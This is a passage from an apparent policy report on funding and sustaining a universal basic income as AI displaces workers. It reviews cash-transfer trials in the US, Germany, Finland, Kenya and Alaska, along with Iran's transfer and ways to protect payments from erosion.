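If a government created new money to pay a UBI, total spending would rise, and prices would rise too unless output grew as fast. A UBI paid from taxes mostly moves spending from some people to others. It can still raise the prices of things poorer people buy if suppliers can't easily make more of them.

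Housing is the main worry. If tenants in a city where nobody can build spend 30 per cent of an extra $1,000 a month competing for the same homes, rents could rise by as much as $300 a month, and that part of the UBI would go to landlords. Rents would rise less where builders can add homes, and a payment that people keep when they move makes it easier to leave an expensive city. A land tax would recover some of the landlords' gain.

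AI could raise these prices even without a UBI. Altman expected it to make most goods much cheaper, but warned that redistribution would not work if the cost of housing, health care and education kept soaring. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models when that happens. In its model, automation frees workers and materials. If people respond to lower prices by buying far more of the automated goods, producing them uses up the freed resources. If they don't, they compete for scarce things such as land, whose owners gain.

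For example, suppose a household spends $1,000 a month on automated goods and $1,000 on rent, and the price of the goods halves. If it buys twice as many goods, it has nothing extra to spend on rent, but if it buys the same amount, it and its neighbours each have $500 more to bid for a better home. The paper's results come from simulations, so they don't show which case is more likely. They suggest that designers should index a UBI to what recipients buy, including rent, rather than to an average that cheap AI services pull down.

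### A fixed sum or a share of output

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that a payment fixed in dollars soon becomes trivial in a fast-growing economy. If GDP grew by 6.2 per cent a year including inflation, a UBI that started at 10 per cent of GDP would be worth 5.5 per cent of GDP after ten years. The paper suggests linking the payment to total output or total capital instead.

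Linking a basic income to output gives everyone a stake in growth, but the payment then falls in a recession, when more people need it. Linking it to prices protects what recipients can buy but lets them fall further behind owners of capital. A government could combine the two by raising the payment with output and never letting it fall below last year's value after inflation, though it would need reserves for bad years.

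Elon Musk has proposed payments more generous than a basic income. He calls "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" the best answer to unemployment caused by AI (quoted in Rajan 2026, *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*). Musk expects AI and robots to make work optional within 10 to 20 years and to end poverty, so that nobody will need to save.

If a high income meant $60,000 for each adult, it would cost $16.2 trillion a year, about half of present US GDP. For that to be only a tenth of GDP, the American economy would have to produce $162 trillion a year, more than the whole world does now. AGI might eventually make this possible, but a household that stopped saving today would be taking a large risk that it won't happen in time. Some goods, such as land near a beach or in a city centre, would stay scarce at any income.

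### Paying everyone or only people who lose work

Supporters of UBI argue that businesses need it too. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) cites the futurist Martin Ford, who says that if jobs no longer give consumers an income, something else must do so to keep up demand. But supporting people who have no wages or shares is a better reason for UBI than keeping up demand. Owners of AI could keep up demand by spending their profits on more data centres and power plants, while those people stayed poor.

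Critics reply that most people still have jobs, so help should go to those who have lost them. If AI displaced 10 million workers, the government could pay each of them $30,000 a year for $300 billion, less than a tenth of the gross cost of a $12,000 UBI. These payments would match that gross cost only if AI displaced 108 million workers, or 40 per cent of adults. They would match the $900 billion estimate of the UBI's net cost at 30 million displaced workers.

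Amodei takes this view for now. He would begin with wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and turn to UBI if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour on a large scale. Gale also suggested wage subsidies and mentioned a government job guarantee, whose effect would depend heavily on the wage it offered.

To target help, however, officials have to identify who should get it, and they can rarely tell whether someone lost their job because of AI, a recession or bad management. Young people who were never hired have no lost job to show, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the clearest sign of harm in this group.

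A law could instead start a UBI automatically when the share of people aged 20 to 54 who have a job fell below a set level. This would be a better trigger than the unemployment rate, which counts only people who are looking for work and so can fall when they give up. An ordinary recession could still trigger the payments, so the law might require the share to stay low for two years first, with targeted help in the meantime.

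The government could start a small payment before the trigger is met. Sending every adult $50 a month would cost $162 billion a year and would give the government a tested list of recipients and bank accounts. Once the trigger was met, it could raise the payment within weeks instead of building a system during a crisis.

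## What cash-payment experiments found

The cost estimates in the previous section assumed that people's wages would stay the same. If a basic income leads people to work less, tax revenue falls and the payment costs more than estimated. Economists have tested whether people work less by giving cash to people chosen at random and comparing them with a control group that gets little or nothing. They have also studied places that pay everyone.

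### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

The most thorough American trial grew out of Sam Altman's belief that some form of basic income might become necessary as AI replaced workers. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through the research group OpenResearch, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month and another 2,000 people $50 a month. All had low incomes and were aged 21 to 40 at the start. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 per cent. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues followed both groups through surveys, employers' records and time diaries on a phone app (*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, 2024). The table uses their January 2026 revision.

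| Outcome | $1,000 group compared with $50 group |
|---|---|
| Paid work | 1.3 hours a week less |
| Share with a job | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Participant's own income, without the payment | $1,800 a year lower |
| Household's income, without the payment | $3,200 a year lower |
| Average spell without a job | 0.8 months longer (7.8 months in the control group) |
| Pay and quality of jobs | No improvement |

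Recipients were less likely to be employed than the control group, by 2.3 percentage points in surveys and 6.6 in employers' records. Those records leave out gig work, which could have explained the difference between the two figures, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into it. Surveys may therefore understate how much people cut back on work, which is a problem for the many trials that rely on surveys alone.

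Recipients' partners cut their working hours by about as much as the recipients did. Households earned 28 cents less for each extra dollar they received. A universal scheme would pay both partners, so a trial that pays one adult per household may underestimate the effect on each worker.

People spent most of the freed time on leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare or looking for work, and few used the money to find better jobs. They became more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so did not clearly increase. People in their twenties and people without a degree seemed to cut back on work more than others. Some of the younger ones may have been studying, although the effect on education was too small to be sure of.

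Most of the money went on everyday goods and services. In an earlier draft, Vivalt and colleagues could trace only about 32 per cent of the payments to higher spending, but they thought the true share was greater because people forget purchases when they answer surveys and the recipients had saved very little. Recipients were slightly more likely to move house.

The effects on health were disappointing. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found that recipients were much less stressed, had more secure access to food and were more satisfied with their lives, but only for a short time. They went to hospitals and dentists more often, yet their physical health did not improve, and any improvement in their mental health disappeared after the first year. Many American pilots last only a year, and this one would have looked like a success if it had ended then.

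### €1,200 a month in Germany

More than two million people applied for a German trial that began in 2021. A charity, Mein Grundeinkommen, paid 107 of them €1,200 a month for three years, and researchers compared them with 1,580 applicants who were not paid. Everyone in both groups lived alone at the start, was aged 21 to 40 and had an after-tax income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month.

*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference in employment. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and some moved from full-time to part-time jobs. But the study had so few recipients that these changes could be due to chance.

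The American and German trials found the same estimated fall in working hours, but only the American trial, with almost ten times as many recipients, was large enough to detect a change of that size. The employment results are also compatible, because the German data cannot rule out a fall of up to 5 percentage points.

The results for well-being conflict. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that German recipients had better mental health, a stronger sense of purpose and greater life satisfaction. Life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person past about a sixth of the population. Recipients also slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. The March 2026 update shows that nearly all of the overall gain remained 18 months after the last payment.

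Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the German payments gave people more control over their lives because each recipient lived alone at first, while the American payments went to households of about three people. German recipients could also rely on near-universal health insurance and stronger public benefits. The American participants were poorer, though, so one would normally expect the money to do more for them.

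Savings may explain why the German gains lasted. German recipients reported saving about a third of the money, which would leave them with roughly €14,400 at the end, or a year's payments. American recipients had almost nothing left. But the German well-being results rely on self-reports from 107 people, and the control group knew it had missed out on €43,200. Bohmann and colleagues checked whether disappointment could explain the gap and concluded that it probably did not. A larger trial would still be worthwhile before anyone bases policy on the result.

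### Finland replaces a benefit

In a 2017–2018 experiment, Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people a basic income of €560 a month in place of a minimum unemployment benefit of the same size. They did not have to look for work, and they kept the money if they found a job.

The basic income made people better off mainly if they worked. Before it, someone who took a full-time job lost much of the new wage to taxes and withdrawn benefits. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen calculated in *Removing Welfare Traps* (2022) that the basic income reduced this loss by 23 percentage points, or €460 on a wage of €2,000 a month. Even so, recipients worked no more days in the first year than the control group.

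In the second year, recipients worked about six more days than the control group. The government had tightened the rules for other unemployed people at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the basic income. Recipients also reported being more satisfied with their lives, but fewer than a third of them answered the survey.

Advocates had hoped that unemployed people would take jobs once work paid better, while critics had feared that they would stop looking for work once nobody checked on them. The VATT Institute for Economic Research, where two of the researchers worked, points out that the experiment improved work incentives more than any realistic national policy could. Something other than money, such as poor health, outdated skills or a lack of suitable jobs, was probably the obstacle to work for this group.

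### Why small American pilots disagree

American cities and charities ran at least 122 temporary cash pilots between 2017 and 2025, paying out $481 million. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reviewed the 30 that assigned payments at random and published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points. In the four largest pilots, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points.

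| Pilot | People paid | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | −4 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | −4.1 points |
| Compton, California | 695 | −5 points |
| The other 26, on average | 185 | +1.4 points |

The average for all 30 pilots gives the same weight to a pilot with 100 recipients as to one with 3,202. Weighting each pilot by its number of recipients changes the result from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 0.4.

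Individual small pilots are also unreliable. Half of them paid 151 people or fewer. With 150 recipients, 175 controls and about half of each group in work, chance alone could easily produce an employment gap of 11 percentage points in either direction. The published effects range from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, which is much too wide a spread to reveal an effect of 3 or 4 points.

In the average pilot, 37 per cent of participants also stopped answering surveys, and in the Los Angeles pilot 55 per cent did. If people who found good jobs were too busy to reply, or people with bad news preferred not to, the results would be biased, and a bigger sample would not fix that. The pilots also overlapped with the pandemic or its aftermath, when the government was sending out large payments of its own or prices were rising quickly.

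Advocates sometimes cite before-and-after comparisons, which are weaker evidence. Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* reports that employment among participants in a Seattle pilot rose from 37 to 66 per cent, but some of them would have found work anyway as the economy recovered. The organisation's chart of nine pilots is more useful because it compares recipients with control groups.

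### Twelve years, two years or all at once in Kenya

Cash can have different effects in a poor country. In 2018 the charity GiveDirectly began making monthly payments, worth about 75 cents a day, to adults in rural Kenyan villages. It promised the payments to some villages for 12 years and to others for two years. Adults in a third group of villages each got about $500 at once, close to the two-year total.

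Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) surveyed the villages after about two years. By then the two monthly groups had received the same amount, so any difference between them came from what they expected to receive later. People promised 12 years of payments started more businesses than people promised two. Many of them turned their small monthly payments into a lump sum by joining savings clubs, where members take turns collecting everyone's contributions. Villages paid in a lump sum also did well. Total hours of work did not fall in any group, but people worked less for wages and more for themselves.

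A poor farmer may have a good use for $500, such as buying stock for a shop, but no bank that will lend it. Spending money on better food can also make people more productive. An American with a low-paid job is less likely to be held back by a lack of credit or food, and so is more likely to use extra money to take time off.

The result also suggests that a temporary trial of a basic income may underestimate the investment that a permanent payment would encourage, and that a government that keeps threatening to end the payment would lose some of that benefit. The experiment can't yet show how people behave after 12 years of payments, because the last payments are due around 2030.

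### When a whole population gets the money

A trial that pays 1,000 people among millions cannot show what happens to shops, rents and wages when everyone gets money. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied these wider effects in another GiveDirectly programme, which gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in an area of 653 Kenyan villages. The payments equalled about 15 per cent of the local economy's yearly output. They went to two thirds of the villages in some districts and one third in others.

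Each dollar given raised local output by about $2.50, because recipients bought from neighbours, who then had more to spend. Households that received nothing also consumed more. Prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent, probably because local shops and workshops could serve more customers without expanding.

But the money came from donors abroad. If the villagers had paid for it through taxes, those who paid would have had less to spend, and the boost would have been much smaller.

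Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The economists Jones and Marinescu (2022) estimated what would have happened without it by combining data from other states to match Alaska in the years before the dividend. They found that the dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs but raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less, while extra spending at local businesses created jobs for others.

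That result is reassuring but limited. The dividend was $1,606 in 2019, about an eighth of a $12,000 basic income and too little to live on. It may also have reduced hours, since Corinth and Mayhew cite another study, based on census survey data, which found that the dividend reduced work somewhat among both men and women.

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific nation of about 40,000 people, began a national basic income in November 2025. Every resident citizen gets about $200 every three months, or about $800 a year. That is a little over a tenth of the country's output per person, comparable to a payment of $12,000 a year in the United States. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States helped pay for under a treaty between the two countries.

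The Marshall Islands' basic income is the closest existing example of a universal payment large enough to affect a national economy, but it will be hard to evaluate. Because everyone is eligible, there is no control group. Marshallese citizens can also move freely to the United States, so changes in employment may partly reflect who stays. Researchers could compare the islands with neighbouring Micronesia and Palau, which have similar treaties with the United States. Even then, prices will depend more on shipping costs than on the basic income, because the country imports much of what it consumes.

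### The effects on one scale

The table gives the results in hours of work lost per year for each extra $1,000 a year. For example, people in OpenResearch's main group received $950 a month more than the control group, or $11,400 a year. They worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, or 68 fewer hours a year, which is about 6 hours for each extra $1,000 (68 ÷ 11.4).

| Study | Extra money per year | Hours lost per $1,000 | Earnings lost per dollar |
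|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, participant | $11,400 | 6 | 16 cents |
| OpenResearch, household | $11,400 | 11 | 28 cents |
| Germany | About $15,600 | 4.5 | 12 cents |
| Alaska | About $1,600 | About 12 | Not estimated |
| Kenya, monthly payments | About $270 | None found | None found |

The Alaskan figure assumes that part-time workers do 20 fewer hours a week than full-time workers. If 1.8 per cent of adults switched to part-time work, the average adult would work about 19 fewer hours a year. This is a rough upper estimate, because families also receive dividends for their children, so the extra money is larger than the table shows. Still, hours can fall even when a study finds "no effect on employment". Finland is missing from the table because its scheme gave people little extra money unless they found a job.

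These estimates are imprecise. Allowing for chance, the true OpenResearch effect on participants could be anywhere from about half an hour to 11 hours lost per $1,000. For Germany, the range is from 11 hours lost to 2 hours gained.

At OpenResearch's rate, a $12,000 basic income would lead an adult to work about 71 fewer hours a year, just under two full-time weeks. Wealthier people might cut back more. Corinth and Mayhew cite research on American lottery winners, who earned 52 cents less for each dollar of extra unearned income. In the OpenResearch trial, participants with higher incomes also cut back more. But under a tax-funded scheme, most high earners would pay more than they received, so they would have no extra income.

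Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the fall in work reduced tax revenue by about 4 cents for each dollar paid out. For a national scheme costing $3.24 trillion gross, the lost revenue would be about $130 billion. The German estimate was nearly 8 cents per euro, although the true loss could be zero. Both losses are small compared with the payments, but neither estimate includes the effects of the taxes needed to fund a real scheme.

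### Two readings of the same trial

Sceptics can describe the OpenResearch trial as a poor use of $36,000 per person. After three years, recipients were no healthier, had no better jobs and had saved almost nothing. They and their partners worked less, by an amount that would be large across a whole country, and the effect grew during most of the trial. Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should work to fund someone else's leisure.

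Advocates can reply that 1.3 hours a week is about 16 minutes per working day. Even after earnings fell, the average household had $8,200 a year more than it otherwise would have. People with tiring, badly paid jobs chose to use part of the money to work less, as richer people do when they take longer holidays. Vivalt and colleagues see support for both sides and stress that recipients' choices show how much they value time away from work.

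Supporters and critics disagree more about the purpose of the payment than about the numbers. It did badly at improving health or careers, but it succeeded in giving poor people more money and more choice, because most of each dollar stayed with the household. In rich countries, there is little evidence that cash raises employment, as some supporters promise, or that it makes people stop working, as some critics predict.

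### What would still hold if AI did most of the work

The sceptics' main objection, that people work less when they are given cash, would be much weaker in an automated economy. When someone gives up an hour of work that pays $20, society loses about $20 of output if no machine can do the work, but only $2 if an AI system can do it for $2. A fall in hours might even help, by leaving more of the remaining jobs for people who want them.

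The good results might not carry over either. Most of the trials in rich countries gave people cash on top of a wage. The payments raised a typical OpenResearch household's income from about $30,000 a year to about $42,000, before any cut in working hours, whereas a worker who lost a $40,000 job and received $12,000 would be much poorer. How people feel when they receive a supplement is weak evidence of how they would feel if the same sum were all they had. Corinth and Mayhew also doubt that the pilots' results would apply after AI had transformed the labour market.

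The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that, besides income, a job gives people a structure for the day, contact with others, a shared purpose, status and activity. Drawing on her work, Bohmann and colleagues think the German recipients may have been happier partly because they kept their jobs. If so, the trial's most encouraging result, the gain in happiness, might not hold for people who lose their jobs to AGI.

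*Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a policy brief, compares basic income with a job guarantee, under which the government offers work to anyone who wants it. It concludes that cash gives people autonomy and safety but does not by itself provide meaning, status or a daily routine. The long-term unemployed may therefore gain more from a guaranteed job, while others may prefer the freedom of cash.

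A guaranteed job might not give people much status if everyone knew that a machine could do it better. But losing a job may be less humiliating when most other people have lost theirs. The OpenResearch trial gives little reason to expect attitudes toward work to change quickly. Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients came to value work more and thought worse of people who did not work. Attitudes might change in a country that paid everyone for decades, but no trial has lasted long enough to test this.

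The experiments also leave open how a national payment would affect prices. The Kenyan villages had spare capacity to meet extra demand, and AI could create plenty of it in software and manufacturing, but not in land. A trial spread over 19 American counties was too dispersed to change rents, so it offers no evidence on how much of a national payment would go to landlords.

The largest gap in this evidence is that none of the schemes described here raised participants' taxes to fund the payments. The money came from donors, companies, oil revenue or an existing government budget. In the previous section's example, someone earning $40,000 would pay as much in new tax as they received, so the trials' main finding would not apply to them. But they would keep 30 cents less of each extra dollar they earned, and the trials did not test how people would respond to that.

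The Finnish result hints that some people respond little to such incentives, since recipients kept far more of any new wage and still worked no more in the first year. But those recipients were unemployed, and people who already have jobs may react differently to a higher tax. If AI replaced most wages, the important reaction would come from the companies and investors who paid the tax, who could move profits abroad or build fewer data centres. Giving cash to households doesn't test whether they would.

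## Keeping payments going when workers have less leverage

A basic income has to last for decades, including years when the government may no longer need the recipients' work. Two works from 2025 give reasons to doubt that it would: the essay series by Drago and Laine (2025), *The Intelligence Curse*, and a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

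1. Governments and companies share income with ordinary people partly because they need those people's work, taxes and consent.
2. AGI would do most of the work, and the companies that own it would pay most of the taxes. Automated policing would make consent matter less.
3. Governments and companies tend to cut spending that no longer brings them anything.
4. They may therefore cut any payment that rests only on goodwill.

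History gives some support to the claim that governments provide more for people they need. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states built schools when they wanted educated workers, and extended political rights when they wanted motivated soldiers. Even dictators depend on police officers who could refuse an order. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons would remove that risk, and could let a government stop a protest before it grew.

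Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution can itself weaken people's position. A government that pays people from AI income, rather than relying on their taxes, has less need for their cooperation and could suspend payments to those who protest. Citizens might live comfortably on such payments for years while losing the influence they would need to resist a cut.

Drago and Laine compare a future in which workers have less leverage with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine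 cite, explain the difference by arguing that rulers of oil states share more when they face a credible threat of revolt.

### Votes, abundance and Norway

People who lose their jobs can still vote, which is a strong reason to expect payments to continue for as long as elections decide what governments do. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies pay them large pensions that politicians are afraid to cut. Unlike pensioners, people who have never had a job could not point to a lifetime of contributions. But people without work might be a majority of voters, which pensioners are not.

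Sharing should also take a smaller fraction of output as the economy grows. A basic income of $12,000 a year, about a tenth of American output today, would be only a hundredth if the economy grew tenfold. Owners of AI who would fight giving up a tenth of output might not bother to fight over a hundredth. But Equatorial Guinea shows that being able to afford payments doesn't guarantee that they will be made. A payment that is small relative to total output might also buy little if AI companies outbid people for land and energy.

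Drago and Laine accept that Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic. They cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. That is encouraging for today's democracies. However, Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, so it still needs its workers, and we can't infer from it how a democracy behaves when workers contribute almost nothing.

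The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on AI continuing to improve, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises. If progress stalled, workers would keep more of their leverage and the danger would be smaller.

The argument shows that there is a risk, but it is not a forecast. An established democracy seems unlikely to abolish a popular payment. Letting the payment shrink is easier, and both Alaska and Iran have done that for reasons unrelated to AI.

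### Alaska's formula and the 2016 veto

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into a Permanent Fund. Legislators can spend the fund's earnings, but spending its principal would require another amendment. In 1980 they decided to pay some of those earnings to residents. Their first plan was to give each adult $50 for every year of residence since 1959, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*. The US Supreme Court struck it down, and in 1982 the state began paying every eligible resident the same amount.

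Under the formula set by law, the state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21 per cent of the total, and divides half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $3 billion a year, the five-year total would be $15 billion and the dividend pot $1.575 billion, or $2,500 each for 630,000 people.

The formula held for more than three decades. In 2016 legislators approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. The legislature did not try to override the veto, which would have required a three-quarters vote. Each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,000. According to the Associated Press (2017), Walker said the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends.

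A serving state senator and two former legislators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) because the state constitution forbids reserving revenue permanently for one purpose. The 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund, but not money coming out. The dividend must therefore "compete for annual legislative funding" like any other programme, regardless of the amount the formula produces.

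Since then the amount has depended on each year's budget. It reached $3,284 in 2022 (Daily Passport) and fell to $1,312 in 2023 (Petersburg Pilot, *Application period open for 43rd year of Permanent Fund dividends*, 2024). It rose to about $1,700 in 2024, then dropped to $1,000 in 2025, although the governor had proposed about $3,900. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) called the 2025 payment the smallest in the state's history after adjusting for inflation. Residents got another $1,000 in 2026, plus $200 for energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026).

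Alaska's Permanent Fund has ample money. It held $91.9 billion in 2026 and sent the state $3.8 billion, about two thirds of the revenue legislators can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Paying $1,200 to 600,000 people costs $720 million, less than a fifth of that transfer. Alaska has no state income tax, so a bigger dividend would mean either less money for schools and police or a new tax.

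Elected politicians chose public services over cheques, and many voters may agree with them, so this doesn't look like an elite seizing the money. But a displaced worker who relied on the dividend would have lost 60 per cent of it between 2022 and 2023.

### Iran's transfer and inflation

Iran used to sell fuel to its people at a small fraction of the world price. Petrol cost about 10 US cents a litre, and most of the benefit went to richer households, which used more energy. In December 2010 the government raised energy prices sharply and began paying 455,000 rials (then worth $45) a month for each person. *Universal Basic Income by Default* (Karshenas and Tabatabai, 2019) describes what followed.

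The government had planned to pay only poorer households, but so many people disputed their classification that it paid nearly everyone. The money went to heads of households, so it was not strictly a basic income. An average household received about two thirds of the minimum wage, and the payments totalled 6.1 per cent of GDP in the first year. In the poorest tenth of rural households, they covered about 80 per cent of spending.

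The payment was also more than the reform could pay for. The law implied about $17 a month, but the government set it at nearly three times that. The office that ran the scheme had to borrow from the central bank in its first year. International sanctions and loose monetary policy then pushed inflation above 40 per cent.

The government never raised the payment to keep up with prices. By 2013 the payment bought less than half as much as in 2010, and by 2017 only 30 per cent as much. Karshenas and Tabatabai estimate that it had lost around 90 per cent of its original purchasing power after the currency collapsed in 2018.

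Openly removing people from the scheme was much harder. In 2016 parliament passed a law that implied dropping 24 million recipients. The government, which faced an election the next year, removed only 5 million and had to restore 1.5 million of them after complaints. It quietly abandoned another round of exclusions in 2018, after unrest in about a hundred cities.

Iran repeated the mistake in 2022, when it replaced food subsidies with a new cash transfer. *Challenges for Food Subsidy Reform* (Tajmazinani, 2024) found that this payment also had no link to prices and quickly lost purchasing power. In January 2026, the government extended a new purchasing credit to all income groups, apparently to calm nationwide protests (bne IntelliNews, *Tehran's cash handout bid to halt deadly protests*, 2026). The credit was worth about $7 a month per person, at a time when Fortune put food inflation at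 64 per cent.

These episodes fit Eibl and Hertog's account, since the government gave way when it feared unrest. They also suggest what people could lose if AI made protest ineffective. But the payment lost its value because of sanctions, a falling currency and the lack of automatic adjustment for inflation, not because Iran stopped needing workers.

### Ways to protect a payment

| Device | What it guards against | How someone could undo it |
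|---|---|---|
| Constitutional order to pay | A legislature or governor who wants the money for something else | Amend it, interpret it narrowly or defy the courts |
| Individual accounts that owners cannot sell | Officials who would spend a shared fund; recipients who would sell in hardship | Tax or seize the accounts, or stop opening them for newborns |
| Indexing to output | Inflation, and payments that lag behind a growing economy | Suspend the link, cap it or redefine output |
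| Independent trustees | Politicians who would raid the fund | Appoint loyalists or change the trustees' powers |
| Voting shares held by citizens | Managers who would keep the profits | Issue more shares, give founders extra votes or buy citizens out |

Alaska's constitution has protected the fund's principal for half a century, but it doesn't require the state to pay anyone. A stronger clause would send a fixed share of the fund to residents each year, with no vote or veto. This would be rigid, and Alaska's founders considered reserved revenue "a fiscal evil" because it takes spending decisions away from elected politicians. The clause could let a large majority of legislators reduce the payment for one year in an emergency, after which the full amount would return automatically.

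Even a constitutional rule may protect a fund's dollar amount but not its purchasing power. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reported that, for a second year, the state had skipped the transfer that offsets inflation.

An account in someone's own name is harder to cut than a payment that legislators renew each year, because the government would have to take away property rather than just stop paying. This also makes it harder to punish protesters by withholding money. A ban on selling the account matters because poor people may otherwise sell it to get cash immediately. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply. Since 1989, Alaska has barred residents from signing away future dividends, except to government agencies. But from 1991 it let private creditors with a court judgment take up to 55 per cent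 of a dividend, and from 1998 up to 80 per cent.

Indexing the payment to prices would have helped Iranians, but only if its funding had grown too. Raising a payment with prices while borrowing from the central bank to fund it can push prices up further. Setting the payment at a fixed share of output avoids this problem, because the payment grows only as fast as the economy that supports it. The link also has to bind the government, since Alaska's legislators could ignore a formula that tied the dividend to the fund's income.

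Trustees help only if they control the payout as well as the investments. A separate corporation manages Alaska's fund, but politicians decide how much residents get. Giving trustees both jobs gives a small group a lot of power, so someone must be able to remove them for misconduct, but not for paying what the rules require.

Voting shares are the only one of these devices that would give people new leverage in place of their labour. Shareholders can elect directors who will pay dividends. But millions of people with one share each would rarely vote, and founders often keep control through special shares, as Anthropic's have. Citizens could elect representatives to vote their shares as a block, although a company or government would then need to win over only the representatives.

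A sensible design would have the constitution require payment of a fixed share of output into accounts that people own individually. Changing the payment would then require an amendment, and taking back what people had already received would require seizing their property. No legal protection works against a government that ignores its courts, which is a reason to adopt these protections while workers can still strike and still pay most of the taxes.

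### Warning signs

An auditor should first check whether payments continue if nobody acts. Opponents have to act in public to stop automatic payments, but they only have to wait if the payments need a yearly vote. Phrases such as "up to", "may" and "subject to appropriation" show that someone still has to decide whether to pay or how much. Sanders's bill and Anthropic's plan for its fund both leave that decision open. Where a formula exists, comparing its result with the amount actually paid will reveal an unannounced cut.

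Citizens can check whether inflation is eroding a payment by dividing it by an index of the prices they pay. At 3 per cent inflation, a fixed payment loses a quarter of its value in ten years. *Iranians Struggle For Their Daily Bread As The War's Economic Costs Rise* reports that the IMF projected inflation of nearly 69 per cent for Iran in 2026. At that rate, the payment loses about 40 per cent of its value in one year. Dividing the payment by output per person shows whether recipients are falling behind the rest of the economy, even when prices are stable.

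Recipients also need standing (the right to bring a case in court) and a definite sum to claim. The Alaskan plaintiffs got a hearing but lost because the constitution did not guarantee the dividend. Karshenas and Tabatabai think Iran could let its transfer dwindle partly because it had never presented the money as a citizen's right. Nobody can enforce a claim on a fund that hasn't named its recipients, such as Anthropic's.

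New eligibility conditions are another sign of trouble. Alaska began excluding people with felony convictions in 1989 and some with lesser convictions in 1996. Iran removed 840,000 people in 2016 under vague criteria and had to restore 60 per cent of them. Such exclusions save little at first, but they set a precedent for letting officials choose who gets paid.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where the government gets its money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If the share from taxes on AI companies rises towards the Saudi figure, the government will depend much less on its workers, and a payment that still needs a yearly vote will be much less secure.

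## Sending money across borders

A payment protected by one country's constitution reaches only that country's residents. Sanders's fund and the SpaceX shares would go to Americans, about 4 per cent of the world's people. AI could replace workers anywhere, but Irwin and colleagues point out that a few rich countries have most of the leading AI companies and chips. Those countries can decide how to tax the companies, while other countries mostly rent computing power from abroad.

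Automation could also stop poor countries from getting richer through exports made with cheap labour. Korinek and Stiglitz warned of this in 2021, as *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) recounts. Suppose a shirt takes an hour to sew. A company in a rich country can pay $20 for that hour at home, or $2 abroad plus $1 for shipping. If a robot at home can do the work for $2.50, the company saves 50 cents a shirt by bringing the factory back, even though the robot costs more per hour than the foreign worker. To keep the job, the worker would have to accept less than $1.50 an hour. The poor country loses the wages and the exports, and it can't tax the robot because the robot is in another country.

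The loss may come slowly, because today's AI affects fewer jobs in poorer countries. AGI could even help them catch up. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes one future in which AGI gives them cheap medical, scientific and teaching expertise, and another in which rich countries no longer need their workers or resources and bypass them. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* cites an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030. Developing countries outside China, which have more than half of the world's people, would get only $1.7 trillion of that, or 11 per cent.

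### What a global dividend would pay

One per cent of gross world product (GWP) is about $1.26 trillion in 2026. Divided among 8.3 billion people, it comes to $152 each a year. That is less than a day's pay for a typical American worker. In Malawi, where output is very roughly $550 a person, it would add more than a quarter to the average income. It would also buy more there than in America because local goods are cheaper.

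| Yearly sum | Total | If everyone shares it | If the poorest tenth share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What NVIDIA would owe today under the Windfall Clause | $1.3 billion | 16 cents | $1.57 |
| Aid from rich governments in 2024 | About $210 billion | $25 | $253 |
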